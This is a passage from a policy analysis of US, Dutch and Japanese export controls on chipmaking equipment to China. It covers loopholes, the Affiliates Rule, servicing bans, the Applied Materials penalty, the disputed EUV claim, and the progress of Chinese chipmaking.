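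The lists look alike but are based on different tests. A fab that makes 7-nanometre processors for Huawei phones fails the American test because of the kind of chip it makes. To stop an unlisted machine from reaching the same fab, Dutch or Japanese officials would need some evidence connecting the sale to weapons. They could argue that advanced chips in general strengthen China's armed forces, as the Dutch government did to justify its control list. But a catch-all decision concerns a particular export, so it needs a more specific argument.

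The MATCH Act's sponsors call the resulting gap between American and allied companies "Allied Asymmetry" (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act*, 2026).

### Restricting a fab or restricting a company

The American end-use control applies to individual fabs, so it treated SMIC's 14-nanometre and 28-nanometre fabs differently. But a company that runs both kinds can order a machine for the older fab and later move it to the more advanced one, or send spare parts and engineers there. TrendForce notes that chipmakers could buy equipment through unlisted fabs and then redistribute it within the group. Such a transfer may break the terms of the sale, but the supplier can act only if it notices. A company can also convert a fab from older chips to newer ones after the machines arrive.

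Restricting the whole company removes most of the benefit of such transfers, because no fab in the group can lawfully get the goods. A company-wide rule is also easier for suppliers to follow, because an order names the company but not the production line's technology. But suppliers lose more sales, and the rule also affects production of many chips that no government has said it wants to stop. SMIC, for instance, makes many more wafers with older processes than with its 7-nanometre process. The MATCH Act would impose company-wide restrictions on SMIC and four other Chinese chipmakers.

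### The rule on affiliates

The reach of a company-wide restriction depends on whether it covers subsidiaries. BIS has traditionally applied an Entity List entry only to the legal entity it names, so a legally separate subsidiary could keep buying unless BIS listed it too. A company can set up a new subsidiary much faster than an agency can investigate and list it.

The Affiliates Rule was meant to close this gap. It automatically extends Entity List restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed companies (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). It also applies to companies owned by organisations on a separate list of military buyers or by certain targets of financial sanctions.

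Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks, gives an example. Listed company A owns 35% of company C, and listed company B owns 15%. Their shares add up to 50%, so C is restricted. If C owns 50% of company D, D is restricted too. A and B together have an economic interest of only 25% in D (half of 50%), but the rule restarts the calculation at each level and treats C as if it were fully listed.

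The rule is based on ownership rather than control, and it extends only to a listed company's subsidiaries, not to its parent. It also doesn't restrict a fab that is 49% owned by a listed chipmaker and 51% by an unlisted state investment fund, even if the chipmaker runs the fab. This gap is significant because Chinese state funds often own large stakes in the industry. BIS treats a substantial minority stake held by a listed company as a red flag that calls for further checks, and an exporter that knows of a listed owner but can't establish the size of its stake must get a licence.

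BIS suspended the rule in November 2025, six weeks after publishing it. The law firm Blank Rome's note *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* explains that the suspension followed trade talks between Presidents Trump and Xi in South Korea, after which China suspended its new restrictions on exports of rare earths and permanent magnets. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent signalled an extension, citing efforts to reach a broader deal with China, and BIS later granted it. The rule will take effect after 10 January 2027 unless BIS acts again, which seems to depend more on the trade talks than on developments in Chinese fabs.

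For now, an American company may sell to an unlisted subsidiary of a listed chipmaker if no other control applies, though using the subsidiary as a front for the parent is still illegal. If the rule on such subsidiaries returns, it will bind American companies much more than Dutch or Japanese ones, whose governments have no equivalent for chipmaking equipment, and the gap between them will widen.

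### Would advanced fabs stop without foreign servicing?

The strongest claim for a servicing ban is that it would shut down China's advanced fabs. ChinaTalk reports that some experts expect the machines to stop working within a year of losing support from ASML and Tokyo Electron. When the Dutch government was reportedly preparing a ban in 2024, DatacenterDynamics wrote that SMIC and Huawei would no longer be able to make cutting-edge chips.

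ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, disagrees. He said at an event in November 2026 that if ASML left its Chinese customers' fabs, someone else would immediately start servicing the machines under another brand. 王 (2026) reports in *光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转*, an article for the Chinese news site Guancha, that Fouquet also said this had already happened to other toolmakers, whose former customers' fabs were still running.

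Fouquet has a stake in the answer, but the record on American machines supports him. American companies have been barred from servicing advanced Chinese fabs since October 2022, yet SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for Huawei in 2023 and kept doing so in the years that followed. The fabs kept their American machines going through some combination of local skill, stored parts and smuggling, and they could try the same with Dutch and Japanese ones.

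Much of the skill needed to service the machines is already in China. ChinaTalk found that ASML and Tokyo Electron recruit their field engineers locally, and that the industry often uses subcontractors, which in China would be Chinese companies. If the two companies withdrew, these engineers could work for the fabs or for a new service company, probably at higher pay. ASML sends some specialists from abroad for difficult jobs, and they would be harder to replace.

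Getting parts is the larger problem for a fab. It could buy some from unauthorised suppliers, which copy leaked designs and are common in the industry, or from Chinese companies such as Beijing RSLaser, which makes light sources for lithography. Chinese fabs have also acquired about 270 of ASML's 1980i machines, many of them to make older chips. A company could strip some of these for parts to keep the rest running, though no supplier would recommend it. A ban that covered only advanced fabs would make this easier, because the company's other fabs could still order spares.

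The harm to a fab also depends on the type of machine. ChinaTalk considers Chinese etching and deposition machines to be at or near the level that advanced production requires, so a fab that lost an etching machine could buy a Chinese one instead. However, Chinese companies could not quickly build enough of these machines to replace Tokyo Electron's.

Chinese fabs have no comparable fallback in lithography. SMIC has been testing a Yuliangsheng immersion machine since September 2025. The *Financial Times* compared it to an ASML model from 2008, according to Tom's Hardware. China plans to make five immersion machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to Euronext, citing the technology news site *The Information*. Even if China meets that schedule, the 25 machines would equal only 7% of the number of ASML immersion machines that Chinese fabs have acquired, and each would need months of testing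 before a fab could rely on it.

Forecasts of when this will change vary. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* cites Dylan Patel's prediction that by 2030 China will have deep ultraviolet machines made entirely from domestic parts. The project itself expects Chinese immersion lithography to reach commercial scale in the mid-2030s, according to Tom's Hardware. The two forecasts do not quite contradict each other, since China could build working machines without foreign parts years before it could produce enough of them.

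A general shutdown within a year therefore looks unlikely, and a gradual decline starting in lithography much more likely. Immersion machines would spend more time out of use and align less accurately. This would hurt 7-nanometre production before 28-nanometre production, because 7-nanometre chips rely on multiple patterning, which leaves little room for misalignment. A company could reserve its best machines for advanced chips and move worn ones to easier work, which would shift some of the loss to older chips. The decline might become severe if a part with no substitute, most obviously Zeiss's optics, failed in many machines at once.

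A ban would have drawbacks for the governments as well. Fouquet argues that servicing lets ASML know the condition of its machines, and that a service industry built in China to replace it would remain even if the policy later changed. Engineers who visit a fab every day are well placed to notice that a machine has moved or that the fab has begun making more advanced chips, but this helps enforce the controls only if the information reaches a government. The Dutch minister can attach conditions to export licences, and so could require ASML to report such changes in return for permission to keep sending parts.

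## How do restricted machines and parts still reach advanced Chinese fabs?

Much of the foreign equipment in China's advanced fabs got there legally. Chinese customers spent $38 billion with the five leading suppliers in 2024 "without breaking the law", according to *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China*, a Reuters article carried by ARY News. However, the House Select Committee on the CCP, which compiled the figure, did not examine whether the companies had complied with export law, and it accused none of them of a violation.

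Accounts of "loopholes" often mix lawful sales with smuggling, though the remedies differ. Only a change in the rules will stop sales that a government approves or that need no licence. When someone lies about where a machine is going, the existing rule may be adequate and the problem is enforcement.

### Sales that the rules allow

In 2024 ASML sold $2.98 billion of equipment and services to Chinese companies that were already on at least one of three American restricted lists, and Tokyo Electron sold $1.23 billion. The three big American suppliers together sold $786 million, 56% less than in 2022. One of the lists restricts only investment, so selling to a listed company does not always require a licence.

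BIS also licensed many sales to SMIC. Between January 2021 and December 2024, one supplier applied for 196 licences to sell to SMIC or its listed affiliates. BIS approved 110 and refused 22, with the rest pending or returned without a decision. It approved 39 of another supplier's 66 applications and refused five. The committee thinks the approved goods were very likely not advanced machines, in line with the lenient policy BIS had set for SMIC in 2020.

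Fuller, who studies China's chip industry, calls the processors that SMIC made for Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone "a direct result of loose licensing". Ordinary chipmaking machines can do much of the work on an advanced chip. An analyst interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Huawei, SMIC, and Future of Export Controls* gives the example of a metal deposition machine sold for older chips, which also works on finer patterns because lithography sets the patterns' dimensions.

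### Equipment bought for an older fab

The House committee suspects that Chinese chipmakers may be exploiting this overlap by buying ASML's 1980i for older fabs and moving it to advanced ones, but it does not identify a machine that moved. Chinese orders for the 1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while orders for the more tightly controlled 2050i and 2100i fell to zero. The orders alone are weak evidence of diversion, because Chinese companies were also adding a lot of ordinary capacity and had a reason to buy early in case controls tightened.

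A restricted fab might be able to use machines installed in another fab. John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, complained in a letter that a "wafer bridge" connects two SMIC fabs that are subject to different American rules, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmakers fire back at government's chip sanctions against China*. Through such a bridge, a company could send half-finished wafers from the restricted fab to machines it had bought legally for the other. The bridge makes this easy to do and hard to detect, but it isn't evidence that SMIC does it.

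In another case, an existing fab is moving to more advanced chips. Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, owns Fab 6 in Shanghai. The website of its subsidiary Huali Microelectronics lists the plant as a 28/22-nanometre fab, but in 2025 Huali began developing 7-nanometre chips there with help from the Huawei-backed toolmaker SiCarrier. Huali planned to make a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *US orders chip equipment companies to halt some shipments*.

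In April 2026 the Commerce Department sent letters ordering American suppliers to halt certain shipments to Hua Hong's Fab 6 and its 8a plant, which is believed to be under construction. FDD (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, names Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA as recipients. The letters bind only their recipients, and Reuters noted that Hua Hong might turn to foreign or Chinese suppliers instead. McGuire, quoted in The Standard, said the letters had to cover the American companies' overseas subsidiaries "to have any effect".

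Reuters relied on unnamed sources, but the department's action makes this the best-documented example of ordinary equipment being used in advanced production. The case doesn't show that the suppliers broke the law. A company that equipped Fab 6 for 28-nanometre chips would have violated the end-use control only if it knew, or had reason to know, about the fab's new purpose.

### Substitute buyers and front companies

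When the United States lists one Chinese company, another may start buying in its place. Lam Research's sales to companies already on a restricted list fell by about $900 million between 2023 and 2024. Over that period, its sales to all companies listed by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. Most of that money came from buyers that Washington had not yet listed at the time. The House Select Committee on the CCP concludes that Lam "may have" redirected sales to substitute buyers, but says it is not alleging anything illegal.

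Two of the later-listed companies, the chipmakers SwaySure and Pengxinxu, belong to an investment group owned by the city of Shenzhen. The group also owns SiCarrier and Pengxinwei, a chipmaker that the United States had listed in December 2022. Pengxinwei's listing would not have extended to SwaySure or Pengxinxu under the suspended Affiliates Rule, which covers a listed company's subsidiaries but not its sister companies. McGuire argues that lists of named buyers cannot keep up with corporate structures this complex.

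A front company conceals the real buyer. On 12 September 2025 the Commerce Department added 32 companies to the Entity List, 23 of them in China. It accused two of the companies of supplying restricted American equipment to SMIC, according to *SMIC in the Crosshairs*, a post on the technology blog techovedas. The department can list a company if it has "reasonable cause to believe" that the company is acting against American interests. It does not have to prove this in court first, so the listing is an accusation, which is weaker evidence than an admission or a conviction.

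### The second-hand market

Chipmaking machines last for decades, and fabs resell the ones they no longer need. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese project had built a prototype EUV machine partly from used equipment. The engineers salvaged components from older ASML machines and bought others through intermediaries and on the second-hand market, according to Modern Diplomacy's summary of the report, *Inside China's Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine*. The project also used parts from old Nikon and Canon machines, often bought on Chinese auction sites such as Alibaba Auction, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*.

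The auctions are well documented, since Reuters reviewed listings for older ASML equipment from as late as October 2025. The connection between the auctions and the prototype depends on unnamed sources. TrendForce (2025) relays that the prototype contains export-restricted Nikon and Canon components, but these could have been in China before Japan restricted them, so they were not necessarily smuggled out of Japan.

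Much of this trade may also be legal. A Dutch or Japanese licence governs a machine's export. If one Chinese company later resells the machine to another, that is not an export from the Netherlands or Japan, though it may break a condition of the original licence. American law also covers transfers within a foreign country, but BIS can enforce it only if it finds out about the sale.

So far, second-hand equipment seems to have helped China's toolmakers more than its advanced fabs. The prototype works well enough for testing, but its optics are far behind those that Zeiss makes for ASML.

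### The Applied Materials case

The clearest violation involved both shipment through a third country and a foreign subsidiary. On 11 February 2026 Applied Materials settled with BIS over 56 illegal shipments and attempted shipments to SMIC, according to the law firm Fenwick's note *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026). The goods were the main modules of ion implanters, worth about $126 million. These were ordinary machines that needed a licence only because of the buyer.

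BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) describes the route in detail. Applied Materials had been building the modules in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and shipping them straight to SMIC. In spring 2020, expecting restrictions on some Chinese customers, its trade staff began to plan a "dual-build" process:

1. After SMIC placed an order, workers in Gloucester partly built the modules.
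2. Gloucester shipped them to the company's South Korean subsidiary, with nearly all the parts needed to finish them.
3. Workers in South Korea completed and tested most of the modules.
4. The subsidiary sent them to SMIC in China, where they were combined with an enclosure and automation equipment from Singapore.

On 25 September 2020 BIS told Applied Materials that it needed a licence to sell these machines to SMIC. The next day a manager told employees that "we need to go into hyper drive" on South Korea. BIS put SMIC on the Entity List in December. Applied Materials made 54 shipments through South Korea between March 2021 and June 2022, and attempted one more before that period and another after it.

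The company's trade staff thought the work in South Korea made the machines foreign. They relied on "substantial transformation", a test customs officials use to decide where a product comes from, and gave most weight to the hours of labour. If the machines had been foreign, the de minimis rule might have left them outside American export controls.

BIS replied that Applied Materials had misunderstood the regulations and that they contain no such test. Production had begun in the United States for a particular SMIC order, and almost all the parts came from Gloucester, so the machines were still American and the de minimis rule did not apply. Throughout this period, the company was also applying for licences to ship the same kind of equipment directly.

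It remains unclear how much work done abroad or how many foreign parts would make a machine foreign. The law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *BIS Imposes Record Penalty on Applied Materials*, criticises BIS for offering no clear standard, which matters to any American supplier with factories in Asia.

Applied Materials' internal documents show that it expected to lose $112–150 million a year if SMIC bought its implanters elsewhere, and more than $1 billion a year if it lost all of SMIC's business. In January 2021 a manager warned that SMIC had several competitors "knocking on their door". According to BIS, the company knew that foreign rivals could quickly produce most of what it sold to SMIC. If it had obeyed the rule, SMIC might well have bought similar machines from one of those rivals.

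The penalty was $252.5 million, which BIS says is twice the value of the transactions and the most the law allows. Applied Materials admitted the conduct and must audit its compliance on sales to China for 2026 and 2027. If it fails to pay or complete the audits, BIS can bar it from exporting for three years. The company says the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their investigations without taking action, according to Particle News' *Applied Materials to Pay $252.5 Million to Settle US Export-Control Case*.

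The settlement came more than three years after the last shipment, and the fine does not get the machines back. The fine was also only about a quarter of what the company expected to lose each year without SMIC.

### Dutch and Japanese cases

Neither the Netherlands nor Japan seems to have brought a comparable prosecution over chipmaking equipment sold to China. In the closest Dutch case, a Rotterdam court sentenced a Russian engineer who had worked at ASML to three years in prison in July 2025 for passing chip-related files to a contact in Russia.

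In Japan's best-known recent export-control prosecution, police arrested three executives of Ohkawara Kakohki, a maker of industrial spray dryers, in 2020 over exports to China. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2021, and in 2025 the Tokyo High Court found that the investigation had been unlawful. The dispute was over whether the dryers matched a technical description in the control list. Chipmaking equipment raises the same kind of question, so Japanese investigators now have a strong reason to be cautious about it.

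The lack of cases could mean that the two governments detect fewer violations, but they also prohibit less. Japan's 2023 list has no entry for ion implanters, so a Japanese company could probably have legally sold SMIC the type of machine that got Applied Materials fined.

### Was an EUV machine operating in China?

On 19 June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had told ASML's executives in a series of meetings that Washington believed one of the company's EUV machines could be operating in China. ASML replied that it had "never shipped an EUV machine to China", nor any part or equipment specially designed for one.

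ASML argued that an EUV machine would be nearly impossible to hide because it is the size of a school bus, weighs about 180 tonnes and needs constant servicing, according to Gore-Langton (2026) in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that the company tracks every EUV machine it has shipped, according to Digital Today's *US claims ASML EUV tools in China, ASML denies any sales*. The Next Web reported that ASML also circulated a paper in Washington titled "No indication of any ASML EUV system in China". The machine that SMIC bought before the Dutch licence lapsed in 2019 is still in the Netherlands, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*.

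Unnamed American officials also made the narrower claim that ASML had exported equipment associated with EUV, including systems for transporting the machines. ASML denies this as well. The officials would not show Bloomberg evidence, saying it was too sensitive, and the Commerce Department did not answer repeated questions about whether it had proof.

A member of the Dutch parliament asked the government about the report. An internal briefing note, *Vragen aan R over het bericht dat de Verenigde Staten ASML beschuldigen* (Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken, 2026), describes Bloomberg's information as *geruchten*, or rumours. In the minister's formal answer on 10 July, *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, Sjoerdsma (2026) wrote that the Dutch authorities act when they have cause to, but had none at that time. He would not say whether the United States had shared any evidence.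 No public evidence has since emerged to support the claim.

China is very unlikely to be running a complete ASML EUV machine. ASML makes only a few dozen a year for a handful of customers, and one of those customers would have had to lose a machine without ASML noticing. The American officials may have picked up signs of the Chinese prototype, which was working by early 2025 and contains parts from older ASML machines. This is a guess, but it would explain how both the officials and ASML could believe what they said. It is also consistent with ASML's denial, because a part salvaged from an older machine is not "specially designed" for EUV.

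### Penalties and inspections

All three countries can punish illegal exports severely:

| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest prison sentence | 20 years | 6 years | 7 years, or 10 if the goods relate to weapons of mass destruction |
| Largest fine for a company | Civil fine of twice the transaction's value, or a fixed sum if that is higher | About €1 million, or in some cases 10% of annual turnover | ¥700 million to ¥1 billion, or five times the value of the goods if that is higher |
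| Loss of trading rights | Denial order | Loss of export licences | Export ban of up to three years |

For a company as large as ASML, a Dutch fine of 10% of turnover would exceed €3 billion, far more than any penalty BIS has imposed. But when companies decide whether to risk a violation, the chance of being caught probably matters more than the size of the fine.

BIS has its own investigators, but they cover every controlled product and every country. Congress gave all of BIS $191 million for the 2024 fiscal year, less than the agency later fined Applied Materials. The House Select Committee on the CCP wants more enforcement staff, better computer systems and rewards for whistleblowers, including insiders in China.

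Dutch and Japanese spending is harder to isolate, because customs officers, police and prosecutors do much of the work alongside other duties. The Dutch ministry expects few licence applications, so reviewing them shouldn't take many people, but finding out what happens to the machines afterwards takes much more work.

None of the three governments can inspect a Chinese fab without China's consent. BIS officers arrange their visits to buyers with the Chinese commerce ministry. Since October 2022 BIS has put pressure on China to cooperate. If the Chinese government blocks a check for 60 days, BIS can put the buyer on a warning list called the Unverified List, and after another 60 days it can move the buyer to the Entity List. This gives unlisted companies a good reason to want the visit, but has little effect on SMIC or YMTC, which are already on the Entity List. Dutch and Japanese officials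 depend heavily on what buyers declare and suppliers tell them.

Suppliers often know more about the fabs than any official, because their engineers work there. None of the three countries has a general rule requiring suppliers to track every machine they have sold, though the American end-use control does require them to look into what their customers make. ASML (2025) rejected a similar role in a written reply to the Dutch news programme *Nieuwsuur*. It said suppliers could not judge whether a Chinese chipmaker should fall under export controls, and that national security was a matter for governments. This is a reasonable objection to having ASML decide which customers are dangerous, but a weaker reason not to report where the machines are, especially as ASML says it already tracks its EUV machines.

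The House committee would require suppliers to do several things:

- sell only to the final user of the equipment;
- inspect fabs regularly to check that the equipment serves only unrestricted production;
- notify BIS of the equipment they export;
- fit suitable machines with location tracking and report the results when BIS suspects a violation.

Location tracking is technically feasible. Some Japanese makers of machine tools, which cut and shape metal, already install devices that lock a machine if someone moves it. A tracker would show that a 1980i had left the fab it was sold to, but not that SMIC was sending wafers across a bridge or that Hua Hong was converting a 28-nanometre fab, because in both cases the machines stay where they are. Only someone who can see the production line would notice, in practice the supplier's engineers.

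### What the governments tell each other

Sjoerdsma told parliament in his July 2026 reply that the Netherlands and the United States regularly exchange information about export controls. He did not say what information they exchange, so it isn't publicly known whether officials share individual licence applications or intelligence about particular fabs. He added that Dutch authorities decide on enforcement themselves, under Dutch law and after their own risk assessment. An American suspicion therefore does not oblige them to open a case.

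The Dutch government tells parliament very little about exports of chipmaking equipment. When members asked how many licences for chip machine parts in China were in force, the cabinet declined to comment, according to the Tweede Kamer. After a Dutch broadcaster reported that Russia was making chips for weapons on old ASML machines, the government said it could not disclose how many such machines were in Russia, because a company's past exports are confidential (Tweede Kamer (2024)).

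American legislators got around this secrecy by asking the companies. When the House committee requested ASML's sales data, the Dutch minister said ASML could decide whether to answer, according to Tweede Kamer records. All five leading suppliers cooperated, and the committee based its case against allied sales on their figures.

Wassenaar members report to each other when they refuse a licence for something on the common list, but another member may still approve the same sale. The system also does not cover machines that are only on national lists. The EU's rules are stricter. Before a member state approves an export, it must check whether another member has refused an essentially identical one in the past three years. If so, it must consult that country, and explain its decision if it approves the sale anyway. These rules do not cover American refusals, which have no legal weight in the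 Netherlands or Japan.

In 2023 and 2024, ASML applied several times for American licences to send goods to its repair subsidiaries in China and to two Chinese chipmakers, SwaySure and SiEn. BIS had approved none of the applications that the House Select Committee on the CCP reviewed. ASML could still supply the two chipmakers from the Netherlands, because most of its exports from there needed no American licence.

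The effect of a refusal depends on who else makes the machine. If the Dutch government refuses a licence for an immersion machine, the buyer can still try Nikon. Whether that sale goes ahead depends on whether Japan's METI knows about the Dutch decision and agrees with it.

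## What have the controls done to Chinese chipmaking?

China buys far more foreign chipmaking equipment than it did before the October 2022 rules. Its best processors have improved but remain several years behind those made in Taiwan. Chinese companies also supply a growing share of the machines in the country's fabs. These changes are well documented, but it is much harder to estimate how Chinese chipmaking would have developed without the three governments' controls.

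### What China has bought

SEMI, the industry's trade association, counts all chipmaking equipment sold in China, including machines from Chinese companies. ASML reports its Chinese sales every year.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equipment sold in China | $29.6 billion | $28.3 billion | $36.6 billion | $49.6 billion |
| ASML's sales in China | €2.7 billion | €2.9 billion | €7.3 billion | €10.2 billion |

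The total then levelled off at $49.3 billion in 2025, or 37% of the world market, according to ifeng's *国产化率四年翻倍，日本半导体设备巨头在华"失速"* (2026), which cites figures from SEMI and Nikkei.

China's spending with the five leading foreign suppliers also rose, by 66% between 2022 and 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. That implies an increase from about $23 billion to $38 billion. At the committee's exchange rate, ASML accounts for more than half of the increase. The committee's percentages also imply that the American company Lam Research's sales to China grew from about $4.4 billion in its 2023 fiscal year to $6.3 billion in 2024. By then, according to Caixin Global, China provided 44% of Tokyo Electron's revenue and 36% of Applied Materials'.

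The controls therefore did not reduce China's total purchases. Purchases grew fastest in the two years after the rules appeared.

### Stockpiling

Chinese fabs had a reason to buy early, since each new rule made another seem likely. ASML's deliveries are the clearest sign that they did. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, China took 26% of the immersion machines that ASML sold in 2022, 45% in 2023 and 70% in 2024. But its share of ASML's dry machines also rose, from 36% to 64%, although no government had restricted those. The buyers may have feared that dry machines would be restricted too, or they may simply have needed the machines.

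If most of the buying had been stockpiling, it should have collapsed once the stockpiles were full, and at first sight it did. China's share of ASML's machine sales was 49% in the second quarter of 2024, according to TrendForce. HardverFokusz.hu's *ASML* (2026) puts it at 41% for 2024 as a whole and 33% for 2025. In the first quarter of 2026 it was 19%, according to 华侨网's *历史首次，日本五大芯片制造设备制造商对华销售额下降10%* (2026), and China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales was 27%, down from a peak of 50%.

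These percentages exaggerate the fall in sales to China, because the AI boom has raised sales everywhere else. In 2024 China bought 41% of the €21.8 billion of machines ASML sold, or about €2.2 billion a quarter. In the third quarter of 2026 it bought 23% of a much larger total, or about €1.9 billion. ASML's sales to China had therefore fallen by only about an eighth, even though China's share had nearly halved. Sales to China by the five largest Japanese equipment makers fell by a similar proportion, down 12% to ¥1.47 trillion in the year to March 2026, and sales by the three that make wafer-processing machines fell by about 20%.

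Stockpiling thus explains some of the surge but probably not most of it. This conclusion is quite uncertain, because Chinese companies still have reason to fear new restrictions and may still be buying early. Sales figures show when a supplier earned the money but not whether the machine is in use.

### Demand for older chips

The 2022 policy left Chinese companies free to expand production of older chips. They did so on a large scale and still have customers for these chips. SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 90.8% of it from China (Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). Its managers credited AI-related demand, but the products they named were power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers, most of which do not need an advanced process. ASML expects continued construction of Chinese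 fabs to support its sales in 2027 and beyond (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*).

Ordinary demand is the simplest explanation for the purchases of unrestricted machines, but it cannot be fully separated from the other motives, because a 1980i bought for a 28-nanometre fab can also print 7-nanometre chips.

### The House committee's evidence on backfilling

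The best evidence on who replaced whom comes from the House Select Committee on the CCP, which published its findings on 7 October 2025 after an 11-month investigation. The five leading suppliers gave it sales data for their 2022 to 2024 fiscal years and part of 2025. The committee sorted customers by whether they or their known affiliates were on any of three American lists: the Entity List, the Defence Department's list of Chinese military companies and a Treasury list that restricts investment.

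Between 2022 and 2024, American suppliers' annual sales to companies already on a list fell by about $1 billion, while ASML and Tokyo Electron's sales to those companies more than tripled, to $4.2 billion. The committee concluded that allied sales had undermined the American restrictions.

That conclusion holds for the restrictions on named buyers, but most of the $4.2 billion was not backfilling in the strict sense. ASML earned about 70% of it, and no American company could have supplied its main product, lithography machines. Tokyo Electron competes directly with American companies, but its sales to listed buyers were only about 3% of what China spent with the five suppliers in 2024. Counting sales by smaller Japanese companies and sales to advanced fabs that Washington had not listed would increase the amount of backfilling. Even a modest amount may have mattered a great deal to a fab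 that lacked one kind of machine.

Some of the committee's larger numbers include sales to companies that were restricted only after they bought. For example, it found that 45% of four suppliers' Chinese revenue from 2022 to 2024 came from restricted companies, but it counted every company restricted by February 2025. This affects the figures for American suppliers most. In 2024, two of them got 2% of their worldwide revenue from buyers restricted at the time of sale and 20% from buyers restricted by February 2025. For ASML and Tokyo Electron together, the figures were 9% and 19%.

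The committee also took the companies' figures as accurate and combined fiscal years that end in different months, which makes the timing a little imprecise. A more serious limit is that the data show the customer but not the production line, so a machine sold to SMIC may have gone to a 7-nanometre line or a 28-nanometre one.

### SMIC's best process

SMIC uses its most advanced process, N+3, to make the Kirin 9030, a processor that Huawei put in its Mate 80 phones in late 2025. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) found that N+3 is a refined 7-nanometre process, though many observers had expected a 5-nanometre one. It is considerably less dense than the 5-nanometre processes of Samsung and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's leading contract chipmaker.

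A second teardown, *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), compared the Kirin with a cheap phone chip made on TSMC's N6 process. Both chips use late refinements of 7-nanometre technology, but TSMC could buy any machine it wanted, which makes this teardown more useful than the first for judging the controls.

| | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per square millimetre | 113 million | 108 million |
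| Tightest wiring, from one line to the next | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm |
| Patterning that this spacing requires | Quadruple | Double |
| Uses EUV | No | Yes |

SMIC slightly exceeded TSMC's density without EUV, partly by placing the lines in the lowest layer of wiring closer together than double patterning allows. It also used design shortcuts, such as placing electrical contacts directly on top of the working part of the transistor. These methods take more steps and leave less room for error.

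Despite its transistor density, the Kirin is only about as fast as leading Android phone chips from three years earlier. Its fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's low-power cores does 20% more integer work on 1 watt. Part of that gap comes from Huawei's core design rather than the controls on machines.

In 2020 TSMC made Huawei's flagship processor on its 5-nanometre process, N5. American rules then cut Huawei off from TSMC, and its 2025 processor is still made on a less dense process than its 2020 one. The setback began with this restriction on manufacturing services, but the equipment controls, above all the refusal of EUV machines, made it hard for a Chinese fab to undo.

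A teardown of a working chip cannot show how many others on the wafer failed, what the wafer cost or how many such chips SMIC makes. A TechInsights analyst quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date* expects "significant yield challenges", meaning that a large share of chips may be defective. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that China's advanced logic capacity, most of it at SMIC, had grown only slightly since 2020, and that Chinese companies had a low single-digit share of the world market. Given how much Huawei wants these chips, SMIC would probably have expanded faster if it could make them cheaply and in volume.

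Ahmad and Wagner estimate that SMIC could match the density of TSMC's N5, about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, with a further process that does not use EUV. Each of the changes this needs is plausible, but together they would be harder than the step to N+3. Huawei also plans to stack layers of logic and expects to reach 295 million transistors per square millimetre by 2031, counting those in all the layers. Counted the same way, an AMD processor due in 2026 has about 460 million.

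SMIC's progress is also spreading to other companies. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+3 and its predecessor to Hua Hong on the government's orders, which would be consistent with the 7-nanometre work at Hua Hong's Fab 6. A restriction on SMIC alone becomes less effective as more companies learn SMIC's methods.

### Memory chips

Chinese memory is closer to the leaders. Some of the Mate 80 phones that Ahmad and Wagner took apart contained working memory (DRAM) from CXMT with a density of about 0.3 gigabits per square millimetre. That is about 50% above 0.20, the threshold at which the American controls on advanced DRAM begin. Other phones in the same series contained Samsung memory one generation newer, which Samsung has made in volume since 2022.

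CXMT has faced lighter American restrictions than SMIC or YMTC. It was not on the Entity List when the House committee reported, although the end-use control on advanced fabs applied to it. Four of the five leading suppliers counted it among their top Chinese customers. A sister company bought from all five and was not on any of the lists.

YMTC was already past the 128-layer threshold for flash memory when the 2022 rules came out. Flash makers increase capacity mainly by stacking more layers, which depends more on deposition and on etching deep, narrow holes than on lithography. YMTC has therefore suffered less from the lack of EUV than from the loss of American suppliers.

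The memory makers CXMT and YMTC are both expanding. Yole Group's *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* describes CXMT's planned capacity and YMTC's new fabs as a turning point in 2026 for sales of etching, deposition and polishing machines, the types that Chinese toolmakers make best. The controls have not stopped China from making advanced memory, though it holds only a mid-to-high single-digit share of the world market.

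### AI chips

The purpose of the controls was to limit China's computing power, so the number of AI chips it can make is the most important measure of whether they have worked. It is also among the least certain. The House Select Committee on the CCP collected several estimates for Huawei's Ascend processors, China's leading AI chips:

- The US government expected Huawei to make no more than 200,000 in 2025.
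- Press reports put that year's output at the equivalent of 250,000 Ascend 910Cs, then its most powerful model.
- Another analysis expected 800,000 in 2025, then a drop to about 300,000 in 2026.

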